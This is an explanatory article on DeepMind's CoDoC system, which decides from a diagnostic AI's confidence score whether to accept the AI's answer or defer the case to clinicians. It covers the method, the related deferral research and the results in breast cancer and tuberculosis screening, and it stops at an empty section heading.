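# CoDoC: Google DeepMind's system for choosing between a diagnostic AI and a clinician

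## What CoDoC is and the problem it addresses

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a machine-learning system that decides, for each medical image, whether to accept an existing diagnostic AI's answer or send the case to clinicians. Google DeepMind and Google Research described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. The researchers tested it on stored records from breast cancer and tuberculosis screening.

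In breast cancer screening, an existing model, the predictive AI, reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and produces a confidence score between 0 (no disease) and 1 (disease). CoDoC adds a second, much smaller model, the deferral AI, which receives the score but not the image. Depending on the score, the deferral AI either accepts the predictive AI's answer, so the woman's result comes from software alone, or sends the mammogram to clinicians. In the design described by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) in their preprint of the same title, those clinicians then read it in the usual way, without the AI.

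CoDoC chooses between the predictive AI and a clinician before any clinician has given an opinion on the case. Clinicians' past opinions go into training the deferral AI, but once it is running, its only input is the predictive AI's score. CoDoC therefore cannot advise a radiologist who has looked at a scan and disagrees with the software. Dvijotham and colleagues can give the opposite impression because they motivate the work with that kind of disagreement, in which an AI tool and an expert of similar skill reach opposite conclusions and somebody has to pick one.

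### Screening and its errors

Two numbers describe how well a screening test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. If the test flags 8 of the 10, its sensitivity is 80%. If it clears 891 of the 990 women without cancer and flags the other 99, its specificity is 90%. The 99 false positives outnumber the 8 cancers found by about twelve to one.

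Because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, raising specificity by one percentage point prevents about 100 false alarms per 10,000 women, while raising sensitivity by one point catches one more cancer. A predictive AI's operating point is the score at or above which a case counts as "disease". Lowering it catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so a gain in sensitivity or specificity means little unless the other has held steady.

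A false positive in breast screening usually leads the clinic to recall the woman for further tests. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, updated in September 2024, warns that high recall rates cause needless anxiety and put an avoidable burden on the clinics that do the tests.

To guard against error, the UK has two readers assess each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the result. This practice is known as double reading with arbitration. The two readings may not be independent, because in the records that Dvijotham and colleagues used, each reader could see earlier readers' conclusions. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers plus an arbiter as the European standard and single reading as the norm in the United States. It also cites evidence that a second reader can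 improve outcomes and that arbitration lowers recall rates with only a small reduction in cancers found, which makes the UK arrangement harder for any AI system to beat than single reading.

Double reading also takes a lot of staff. UK screening produces more than 2 million examinations a year, and Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* puts the country's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%, almost 2,000 posts. Even so, double reading remains standard. Women in the comparison group of EDITH, a UK trial of AI-assisted screening, receive it, according to University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). In December 2026, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* reported that recruitment had begun.

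In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray cannot confirm the disease, but it can help a clinic choose who should have a confirmatory test. Either a radiologist or an AI model can make that choice. In the records used for CoDoC, the confirmatory test was Xpert, which looks for genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium in sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up. A false positive leads to an unnecessary Xpert test, an expense that adds up in a clinic with little money, while a false negative means that someone with an infectious disease goes home without the test.

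### Different mistakes, and a model nobody can open

CoDoC depends on the AI and the clinician making mistakes on different cases, which their average accuracy doesn't show. In the earlier example of 10 women with cancer, suppose that the AI and a radiologist each find 8. If they miss the same 2 women, choosing between them can never find more than 8. If each misses a different 2, a perfect chooser would find all 10. This second situation is called complementarity. Dvijotham and colleagues cite earlier studies in mammography and diabetic eye disease in which AI models and clinicians erred on different types of case.

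No real chooser is perfect, because nobody knows at the time whether the AI or the clinician is right. But a chooser can use information available in advance to estimate which is more likely to be right about a given image. CoDoC uses the AI's confidence score for this.

Having the radiologist read only some of the cases can save time and reduce errors. A more obvious way to exploit the complementary strengths of the AI and the radiologist is to have both read every case and then combine their answers, but that doesn't reduce the radiologist's workload at all.

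Another option is to retrain the predictive AI to work better alongside clinicians, but hospitals can rarely do this. Regulators may require an approved model to stay unchanged, and its maker may keep the code and training data proprietary. With what the preprint calls a "locked model", the hospital can only feed in images and read off scores, so any fix has to work without changing the model.

### Deferral before CoDoC

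The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer is much older than medical AI. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites 1970 work by Chow, who derived the best possible rule for a system with this "reject option".

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an example to explain when a system should refuse to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty, c. If the probability of disease is p, the answer "disease" has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so its expected penalty is 1 − p. The system should give that answer only when 1 − p is less than c, which means p is above 1 − c. By the same reasoning, it should answer "no disease" only when p is below c. If c is 0.2, the system answers "disease" when p is above 0.8,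 answers "no disease" when p is below 0.2, and refuses in between.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every refusal. In a clinic the price depends on who picks up the case, and how good that person is with cases of that kind. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this into the training objective and named the result learning to defer. Write sᵢ = 1 if the system hands over case i and sᵢ = 0 if it answers. The older approach minimises

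Σ [ (1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × c ],

and learning to defer replaces the constant c with the human's own loss on case i. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every case, so the older method is a special case of theirs.

Their example is a model for detecting melanoma that performs poorly on a non-pigmented form of the cancer. If the penalty for declining to answer is fixed, the model should decline those cases. But if the doctor is even worse at them, declining does harm, and the model should answer even with low confidence. They tested the approach on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so the results did not show how it would work with real clinicians.

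Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated that the ideal rule is to defer to the expert when the model's probability for its best answer is no higher than the probability that the expert is right about that case. A model that gives its best answer a 70% probability should therefore defer to a doctor who is right on 90% of such cases, but not to one who is right on 60%. They also devised a way to train the model and the deferral rule together, and argued that training them separately can fail.

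Suppose patients fall into two groups and the expert never errs on the larger one. A simple model trained alone will be fitted to both groups and may do poorly on each. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can be fitted mainly to the smaller group, with the larger group deferred to the expert. This is a real objection to any method that uses an existing predictive AI unchanged, including CoDoC. Dvijotham and colleagues accept that joint training might bring further gains, though it isn't possible when the model is locked.

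The closest forerunner to CoDoC was a breast-screening study by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. It used nearly 1.2 million examinations from eight sites in the German national programme. Vara, the Berlin company that employs several of the researchers, funded it. The researchers set two thresholds on their model's score. Below the lower one, the AI declared the examination normal, and above the upper one, it warned of cancer. Examinations that scored in between went to a radiologist, who did not see the AI's classification. The researchers simulated this process on past cases, assuming that radiologists would accept every confident AI answer, including warnings.

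On data from two sites not involved in developing the model, the AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The combination, which used the AI's answers only where the AI was strong, beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, while the AI correctly set aside 63% of examinations as normal. At the cancer rate in the example above, the combination would find roughly one more cancer for every 4,000 women screened and raise 40 fewer false alarms.

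However, the comparison was fairly undemanding. Leibig and colleagues compared the system with one radiologist's judgement before the conference at which readers settle doubtful cases. They also counted only cancers that the screening programme had detected, so the data could not show whether the AI would find any that both human readers had missed.

### What CoDoC added, and who made it

Dvijotham and colleagues call the German result promising but note that it covered only one disease, one AI model and one workflow. They tested CoDoC more broadly, using two mammography models from separate developers and five commercial chest X-ray models on records from the UK, the United States and Bangladesh. In the UK data, they compared it with both a single reader and full double reading. According to the published abstract, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same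 rate of missed cancers.

The other part was to package deferral as a wrapper, an addition that fits around a finished model and leaves it unchanged. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write that they wanted hospital staff with no training in machine learning to be able to run it on a single computer. They also wanted it to learn from a few hundred examples and to work with any company's model without access to that model's workings or training data.

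Madras and colleagues had already described a way to work from outside an existing model, by fitting two thresholds to its output. CoDoC changed how the system learns where to defer. It uses an advantage function that estimates, for each score, how much accuracy the combination of AI and clinician gains or loses if the clinician decides. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a deferral rule that relies on a model's confidence is only as good as that measure of confidence, a weakness CoDoC shares with other add-ons of this type.

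Most of CoDoC's developers worked at Google or DeepMind, and Google paid for the study. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham is the first author. Two co-authors came from the NYU Grossman School of Medicine and two from the Stop TB Partnership, which is hosted by the United Nations Office for Project Services. The UK mammograms came from OPTIMAM, an image database built by a team at the Royal Surrey hospital trust with funding from Cancer Research UK. Northwestern Medicine in the United States was also a partner.

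An earlier version of the project had a different scope. Google's research site lists the paper as *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), and the abstract there reports results for lung cancer but not tuberculosis. The abstract in *Nature Medicine* reports results for tuberculosis but not lung cancer.

The team put CoDoC's code on GitHub for anyone to use. In the preprint, they also promised to release the AI scores, clinicians' opinions and true outcomes behind their results, so that others could repeat the analysis without the images.

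Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" and say that it used historic, de-identified clinical data. The patients, the clinicians' readings, and the biopsy and Xpert results were real, but the workflow was hypothetical. The researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if CoDoC had assigned the cases, so its choices didn't affect anyone's care.

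## How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC learns by comparing the predictive AI with clinicians on past cases, score by score. The hospital collects a tuning set of stored cases, and the deferral AI receives three numbers for each one:

- z, the predictive AI's confidence score
- h, the clinician's opinion, which is 1 for "disease" and 0 for "no disease"
- y, the true outcome, also 1 or 0, from a biopsy or an Xpert test

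To obtain z, the hospital runs the stored images through the predictive AI once, and training doesn't use them again.

The opinion h should come from whoever will read the deferred cases. If two readers and an arbiter will read them, h is their final decision. Dvijotham and colleagues set up CoDoC separately for single and double reading in the UK. The tuning set contains opinions from many readers, so the deferral AI compares the predictive AI with an average clinician, who may be better or worse than the one on duty.

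### The advantage function

Dvijotham and colleagues choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and look for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

Both measures describe the whole system, using the clinician's answers on deferred cases and the AI's on the rest. A λ close to 1 emphasizes finding disease, and a λ close to 0 emphasizes avoiding false alarms.

To see which cases to defer, suppose that the AI answers every case, and then hand the clinician only the cases with one particular score z. If z is below the operating point, the AI's answer is "no disease", so it finds none of the cancers at that score. The clinician will find some of them, which raises sensitivity, but will also recall some healthy women whom the AI had cleared, which lowers specificity. The net change is the advantage of deferring:

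A(z) = λ · p(z, h=1 | y=1) − (1 − λ) · p(z, h=1 | y=0)

Here p(z, h=1 | y=1) is the share of all people with the disease who have score z and whom the clinician flags. The other term is the same share among people without the disease.

At or above the operating point, the AI's answer is "disease", so the clinician can only change a result by clearing someone. Clearing a healthy woman removes a false alarm, and clearing a woman with cancer loses a case that the AI had found. The advantage is now

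A(z) = (1 − λ) · p(z, h=0 | y=0) − λ · p(z, h=0 | y=1).

CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. For a given operating point, no rule based only on the score can do better, because deferring at one score doesn't change what the other scores add to the total. Training can also set the operating point that the AI uses for cases that CoDoC doesn't defer.

The rule is closely related to Mozannar and Sontag's, which defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. If λ equals the share of people who have the disease, the objective becomes ordinary accuracy, and A(z) is positive exactly when the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right at that score. Screening programmes would not want that setting, because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. If 1% of women have cancer, setting λ to 0.5 instead makes one missed cancer as bad as 99 false alarms.

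### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tuning set contains 100 women with cancer and 900 without, λ is 0.5, and the scores fall into four bands.

| Score band | AI's answer | Cancers | Found by clinician | Healthy women | Clinician's false alarms | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | No disease | 5 | 2 | 600 | 30 | −0.007 |
| B | No disease | 15 | 10 | 200 | 20 | +0.039 |
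| C | Disease | 30 | 24 | 80 | 16 | +0.006 |
| D (highest) | Disease | 50 | 40 | 20 | 8 | −0.043 |

In band B, the clinician finds 10 of the 100 cancers, which adds 0.5 × 10/100 = 0.050 to the advantage of deferring. The 20 false alarms subtract 0.5 × 20/900 = 0.011, leaving an advantage of 0.039. In band C, the clinician clears 64 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, which adds 0.5 × 64/900 = 0.036, and misses 6 cancers, which subtracts 0.030. CoDoC defers both bands, or 32.5% of the cases.

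The AI alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88.9%. The clinician alone finds fewer cancers but raises fewer false alarms, with 76% sensitivity and 91.8% specificity. CoDoC does better than either on both measures, with 84% sensitivity and 93.8% specificity.

The AI finds none of the 5 cancers in band A, and the clinician would have found 2. CoDoC still accepts the AI's answer there because, at this λ, avoiding the clinician's 30 false alarms outweighs finding those 2 cancers.

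If the hospital raises λ to 0.6, the advantage in band C turns negative and CoDoC defers only band B. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 86.7%, and the clinician reads 21.5% of the cases instead of 32.5%. The objective above doesn't include the clinician's time, but Dvijotham and colleagues say a hospital can add a penalty or limit on deferrals.

### Learning from a small tuning set

A hospital has to estimate the advantage function from its tuning set, but only the cases where the AI and the clinician disagree are useful, because when they agree it makes no difference which of them decides. In the example they disagree on 154 of the 1,000 women, and only 28 of those have cancer. If the clinician had missed 2 more cancers in band C, deferring that band to the clinician would have looked like a mistake.

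One way to find the deferral region is to try many pairs of thresholds, defer the cases that score between them, and keep the pair that gives the best results on the tuning set. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and cite the German breast-screening study as an example. When data are scarce, many pairs tie for best. Suppose the AI gives a woman with cancer a score of 0.31 and clears her, while the clinician finds the cancer. The next lower score on which they disagree is 0.22, for a healthy woman whom the AI clears and the clinician recalls. Lower thresholds of 0.23 and 0.30 then give identical results on the tuning set, but a new patient with a score of 0.26 would be deferred to the clinician only with the threshold of 0.23.

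CoDoC breaks such ties by smoothing the data with kernel density estimation. This method replaces each case with a small bump centred on its score and adds the bumps together. For women with cancer whom the clinician flagged, the estimate is

p(z, h=1 | y=1) ≈ (1/N) Σ K(z − zᵢ),

where K is a bump with an area of 1, N is the number of women with cancer in the tuning set, and the sum runs over those whom the clinician flagged. The other three combinations of h and y get curves of the same kind, and the four curves together give the advantage function. The deferral region begins and ends where the smoothed function crosses zero.

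If the bumps are very narrow, the curves follow every chance variation in the tuning set and the method amounts to threshold search. Very wide bumps blur together scores where the clinician does better and scores where the AI does. The best width depends on the dataset, so Dvijotham and colleagues try several and keep the one that works best on a validation set, a separate group of stored cases.

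Smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the UK mammograms and the tuberculosis X-rays, where the tuning sets were large. Smoothing did better on new cases in the smallest dataset, which came from a US hospital. The preprint describes this dataset's tuning set as under 1,000 samples in one place but gives a figure of 7,074 examinations in another. Only 26 tuning cases had cancer, which probably matters more than the total. Smoothing's advantage on this dataset fits the theory, but it is a single comparison.

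### How much data it needs

The main UK experiment used 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers, far more than the few hundred examples that Dvijotham and Cemgil had in mind. Dvijotham and colleagues used 12,169 of the cases, including 243 cancers, to fit the deferral AI and the other 48,586 to choose between versions of it. When they adapted CoDoC to a US population that was new to the predictive AI, they split 8,783 cases, including 139 cancers, almost equally between fitting and selection.

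These totals are what the researchers had available, and CoDoC may need much less. But a few hundred ordinary screening cases would be too few. At the cancer rate in the UK tuning data, 300 women would include about 6 with cancer, and the AI and the clinician would disagree on only some of those.

A hospital could get around this by deliberately collecting extra cancer cases. The advantage function uses proportions within each group, so 100 women with cancer and 200 without would give a fair estimate if each group was representative. That makes "a few hundred" more plausible.

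Dvijotham and colleagues also report that CoDoC beat both the AI and the clinician in the new US population after training on only 40 local cases, a result they had highlighted in the abstract of the earlier version. At that site's cancer rate, a random sample of 40 cases would contain fewer than one cancer on average, and sensitivity cannot be estimated without any cancers. The 40 were therefore probably not a random sample, and with so few cases the result could depend heavily on which ones the hospital picked.

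Of the three numbers, the true outcome takes the longest to collect. For the UK mammograms, it came from 39 months of follow-up. If the maker updates the predictive AI, the hospital can run the old images through the new version and reuse the opinions and outcomes. But a hospital that buys a new type of scanner may have to wait years for a tuning set with equally complete follow-up.

The tuning cases should also be new to the predictive AI, because a model usually does better on cases that its developers used to build it. A deferral AI that learns from such cases may defer to clinicians too rarely. The UK tuning cases were not entirely new, because the developers had already used them to adjust the predictive AI's settings. According to the preprint, the small US tuning set came from the cases used to train the predictive AI there. The final test cases were separate, so this reuse may have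 worsened CoDoC's results but should not have inflated them.

### Where a single score is not enough

Two women can have the same score for different reasons. One may have a kind of cancer that clinicians nearly always spot, and the other may have a harmless feature that often leads clinicians to recall women unnecessarily. Ideally, a system would defer only the first case to a clinician, but CoDoC has to treat both alike because their scores are the same.

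The deferral AI might be able to tell the two women apart if it also received the image, but a small model would then have much more to learn. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested several deferral models on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read. They combined the radiologists' opinions into one and, as with CoDoC, left the predictive AI unchanged. Adding basic image features to their best model reduced its accuracy from 97.5% to 93.1%, so ignoring the image seems to have helped with this little data.

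That model could also defer a case and show the radiologist the AI's suggestion, an option CoDoC lacks. It deferred 38.2% of cases. When Sun and colleagues allowed only CoDoC's two choices, accuracy was 92.0%, the same as the AI alone and slightly below the 92.3% for radiologists who had the AI's help on every case. The researchers suspect that the two-choice model overfitted, learning chance patterns in the small dataset. On two larger sets of X-rays, two-choice deferral beat the better of the AI and the radiologists by 4.0 and 1.3 percentage points, although the AI's answers there were simulated. CoDoC had used real medical images and human readings almost four years before Sun and colleagues, who call their work on learning to defer the first to use both.

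A single score is especially limiting when the expert is a specialist. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) developed a deferral rule for models that cannot be retrained. They weight every training case twice, once by how well the model did on it and once by how well the expert did. The weight is e^(−loss/γ), so with their setting of γ = 0.5, a loss of 0 gives a weight of 1 and a loss of 1 gives a weight of 0.14. A small network learns to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart, using the model's probabilities for all possible answers rather than a single score. The system defers cases that look more typical of the expert's version.

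On clean data, this method and simpler ones performed about equally well. Soen and colleagues then tested them on small images of skin lesions. The expert was another neural network, usually a larger one, that had trained on only a fifth of the available images outside its specialism. Deferring whenever the model's confidence was low did extremely badly, though the experiment provides little evidence about how real dermatologists would compare. CoDoC should also do better than deferring on low confidence alone, because it uses the clinician's record at each score. But if a clinician is weak on one type of lesion and those lesions are spread across the range of scores, the average at each score won't reveal that weakness.

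### Overconfident scores and unfamiliar images

CoDoC can work with an overconfident AI because it never treats the AI's score as a probability. If the AI is right on only 70% of the cases it scores at 0.95, CoDoC will learn this from the tuning set and can defer those cases if clinicians do better on them. It has trouble when the AI gives the same scores to right and wrong answers.

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case. They showed 3,888 brain scan slices to eight general-purpose and medical models that can answer questions about images, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted answers down to 5% or less. At a 10% limit, answers from the best model, Gemma-4-12B, could be accepted for 24.4%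 of the slices, and those from every other model for at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that rescaling these figures cannot help, because it leaves the cases in the same order. With scores like these, CoDoC could do little more than defer all of the "tumour" answers or none of them. But a figure that a chatbot writes beside its answer is a cruder signal than a purpose-built mammography model's score, so the scores CoDoC uses may separate cases much better.

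In the same experiment, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed between the glioma patients and a group of healthy volunteers. For each of the eight models, higher confidence went with more correct answers in one group and fewer in the other. A hospital that learned its deferral region from one group could therefore defer the wrong cases in the other.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, asked whether it would be safer not to learn a deferral rule. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They compared two models that had learned to defer with five methods that estimate a model's uncertainty. As a system defers more images, its accuracy on the rest should rise. The learned models' accuracy rose at first but then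 fell, after one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

Three of the uncertainty methods behaved as they should, including the simplest, which treats a score near 0.5 as uncertain and a score near 0 or 1 as certain. This is mildly encouraging for CoDoC, which also relies on an ordinary score. But Wundram and Baumgartner had no clinicians' readings, so they measured only whether a system could identify its own likely mistakes. They also found the uncertainty methods overconfident. One method's estimates were so tightly bunched that choosing a threshold depended on the fourth or fifth decimal place.

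The researchers then tried photographs from a camera that had not supplied any of the training images. None of the models classified these well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile. CoDoC would have no special protection against such unfamiliar images. If one happens to receive a score outside the deferral region, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer, and no clinician reads the image.

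## What the tests on breast and tuberculosis screening found

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored cases that they had not used to train it. They counted the AI's answer when CoDoC accepted it, and the decision clinicians had made at the time when CoDoC deferred to them.

In most of the breast-screening tests, the researchers tuned CoDoC twice, once to raise sensitivity while roughly holding specificity, and once to raise specificity while roughly holding sensitivity. To compare CoDoC with the AI alone, they set the AI's operating point midway between the setting that matched the clinicians' sensitivity and the one that matched their specificity. A hospital might choose a different setting, so the "AI alone" figures below show only one of several ways to use the model.

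Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.

| Test | Test cases | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC tuned for sensitivity | CoDoC tuned for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 25,856 (414 cancers) | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | same women | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
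| US community centre | 8,981 (174 cancers) | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| NYU | 7,074 (about 30 cancers) | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | – | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 1 | about 12,000 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.9 / 65.6 | – | 90.5 / 68.3 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 2 | same people | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 62.5 | – | 89.3 / 64.2 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 3 | same people | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | – | 89.2 / 67.7 |
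| Tuberculosis, AI 4 | same people | 89.4 / 62.4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | – | 90.6 / 70.8 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 5 | same people | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | – | 91.8 / 71.7 |

### UK breast screening

The UK test used mammograms from 25,856 women, a random 10% sample of those screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the predictive AI on mammograms from the same women in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020). They chose 39 months because UK women are screened every three years, so this period includes the next round with three months to spare.

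Such a long follow-up makes everyone's sensitivity look low, because some of the 414 cancers may have started growing after the mammogram. Double reading's sensitivity of 67.6% therefore doesn't mean that clinicians overlooked a third of the visible cancers.

When CoDoC deferred to double reading and was tuned for specificity, it found about 283 cancers and raised about 790 false alarms, compared with 280 cancers and 990 false alarms for double reading alone. Human reads per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. If a deferred mammogram takes the usual 2.1 reads, roughly two-thirds of the women would have had their result from software alone.

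CoDoC's improvement over double reading was new. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier evidence for the UK National Screening Committee in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. They found that all 36 AI systems that researchers had compared with radiologists' original decisions were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists. The predictive AI in the CoDoC test was also worse than double reading on both measures on its own, so the improvement came from combining it with double reading.

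The size of the improvement is less clear. The abstract of the published paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), reports a 25% reduction in false positives. In the preprint's table, false positives fall from 3.9% of women without cancer to 3.1%, a reduction of about 20%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded figures could give a reduction of at most 23%.

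The preprint's text also reports a 15% fall in recalls, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Recalls include women who have cancer. Without the roughly 11 per 1,000 whose cancers were found either way, recalls fall from about 37 to 30, or 19%, which agrees with the table. The preprint's abstract also gives the 25% figure, so the mismatch is within one document. The detailed results support a reduction of about 20%.

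In DeepMind's announcement, Dvijotham and Cemgil write that CoDoC achieved its reduction "without missing any true positives". But at this setting CoDoC missed about 131 of the 414 cancers, nearly the same number as double reading. The similar totals don't show that both found the same cancers, because CoDoC could have missed some that double reading caught and found others that double reading missed.

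### What counts as "non-inferior"

When tuned for sensitivity instead, CoDoC had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1%. Compared with double reading, it found about 0.5 more cancers and raised about 10 more false alarms for every 1,000 women screened, or 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Double reading itself raised about 3.5 false alarms for each cancer it found. Some screening programmes might judge the extra cancers found to be worth the extra false alarms.

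Dvijotham and colleagues report this result as a gain in sensitivity at "non-inferior" specificity. Non-inferior here means shown statistically to be no more than five percentage points worse than the comparison. McKinney and colleagues had set the same margin in advance for their own study.

A five-point loss of specificity would affect far more women than a five-point loss of sensitivity. About 16 in every 1,000 women in the UK test had cancer, so losing five points of sensitivity would mean missing fewer than one more cancer per 1,000 women. Losing five points of specificity would mean 49 more false alarms per 1,000, on top of the 38 that double reading already raises. CoDoC's actual loss of one point is far smaller, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers found a gain of 0.8 points in specificity in the same group of women to be highly significant.

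The same issue affects a bolder claim in the preprint, that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of that reader's time. Neither of the two CoDoC settings was better than double reading at both finding cancers and avoiding false alarms. At the setting that needed 0.15 reads per case, CoDoC's sensitivity was 64.4%, against 67.6% for double reading, so it would have found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. It would also have raised about 100 fewer false alarms. At the other setting, which needed 0.34 reads per case, it would have found about 21 more cancers than double reading but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

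CoDoC's results are much stronger against a single reader working without AI. When tuned for specificity, it beat the first reader by 1.7 percentage points in sensitivity and 3.7 in specificity, while referring about one mammogram in seven to that reader.

### Two tests in the United States

One of the US tests used the same predictive AI on patients from a community screening centre, a population it had not been trained on. The preprint's text calls this group "US Mammography Dataset 2", a name it also gives to the NYU data, but its table lists the matching results under "US Mammo Dataset 1".

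The AI did worse in this population than in the UK, and slightly worse than the centre's radiologists on both measures. The radiologists could also consult digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. CoDoC still improved on the radiologists' results. When tuned for specificity, it found as many cancers as they did and cut recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 cases.

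When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 99 of the 174 cancers, compared with 87 for the radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The saving in radiologists' time is also uncertain, because the preprint reports it as 55% but elsewhere reports that CoDoC needed 0.55 reads per case, which would save only 45%.

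The other test, at NYU Langone Health, used a predictive AI from different developers. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer reads. The AI alone had a specificity of 70.0%.

NYU's test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one woman's result changes the sensitivity by more than three points. The sensitivities are consistent with CoDoC and the radiologists each finding 29 cancers and the AI finding 26. For 29 of 30, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it is based on about 7,000 women without cancer, but its exact size varies within the preprint. In the text, recalls fall from 159 to 88 per 1,000, while the specificity in the table implies a fall to about 95.

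### Tuberculosis screening in Dhaka

The tuberculosis data came from an earlier comparison of commercial AI products, *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis*. It recruited people aged 15 or over as they arrived at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. None of the companies had trained their products on these patients. Dvijotham and colleagues used data from 23,954 people with both a usable X-ray and an Xpert result, half to train CoDoC and half to test it.

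Stop TB Partnership's *The results are in* (2021) reported that all five tuberculosis products had outperformed experienced radiologists. A clinic might therefore reasonably use the AI alone. Adding CoDoC at such a clinic would increase radiologists' workload, whereas in breast screening it reduced it.

For three products, that extra work raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, while sensitivity fell by half a point or less. The table's figures imply 8%, 5% and 13% fewer false positives, close to the published range of 5–15%. The second product gained the least, although it performed almost exactly as well as the radiologists.

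With the first product, radiologists read one in every 2.9 X-rays, which is at least 12 readings for each unnecessary Xpert test avoided. The figure is at least 15 for the second product and at least 5 for the third. Whether this saves money depends on how the cost of a radiologist's time compares with that of an Xpert test, which the preprint leaves to later economic research.

The researchers report no superior result for the two most accurate products. Specificity rose by 2.9 and 2.6 points, but sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0. A clinic can make that kind of exchange without a radiologist by raising the AI's operating point. With a five-point non-inferiority margin, the researchers could have presented these results as gains in specificity at non-inferior sensitivity, and it is to their credit that they didn't.

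They then tested whether a better deferral rule could have succeeded where CoDoC had failed, by letting CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral regions and learn them from the test cases themselves. It could therefore pick the ranges of scores in which radiologists had happened to do better than the AI on those cases. With no limit on the number of regions, it could have picked out individual patients and looked almost perfect on any dataset. The limit of ten prevented that but still left CoDoC far more freedom than a rule that has to work on new patients.

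For the two strongest products, even this version barely improved on the AI alone. A rule that has never seen the test cases should do no better, so more training data or a better threshold would not have solved the problem. The radiologists and the AI had almost no complementary strengths that CoDoC could use. Radiologists may still have spotted some infections that these two products missed, but if so, those cases were scattered among scores at which the AI was usually more accurate.

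Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that a clinic could run this limit test on its own records before adopting CoDoC. A poor result would be a good reason not to adopt it, but a promising result would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a rule can score well on the test by fitting chance patterns.

### Unfamiliar readers and older women

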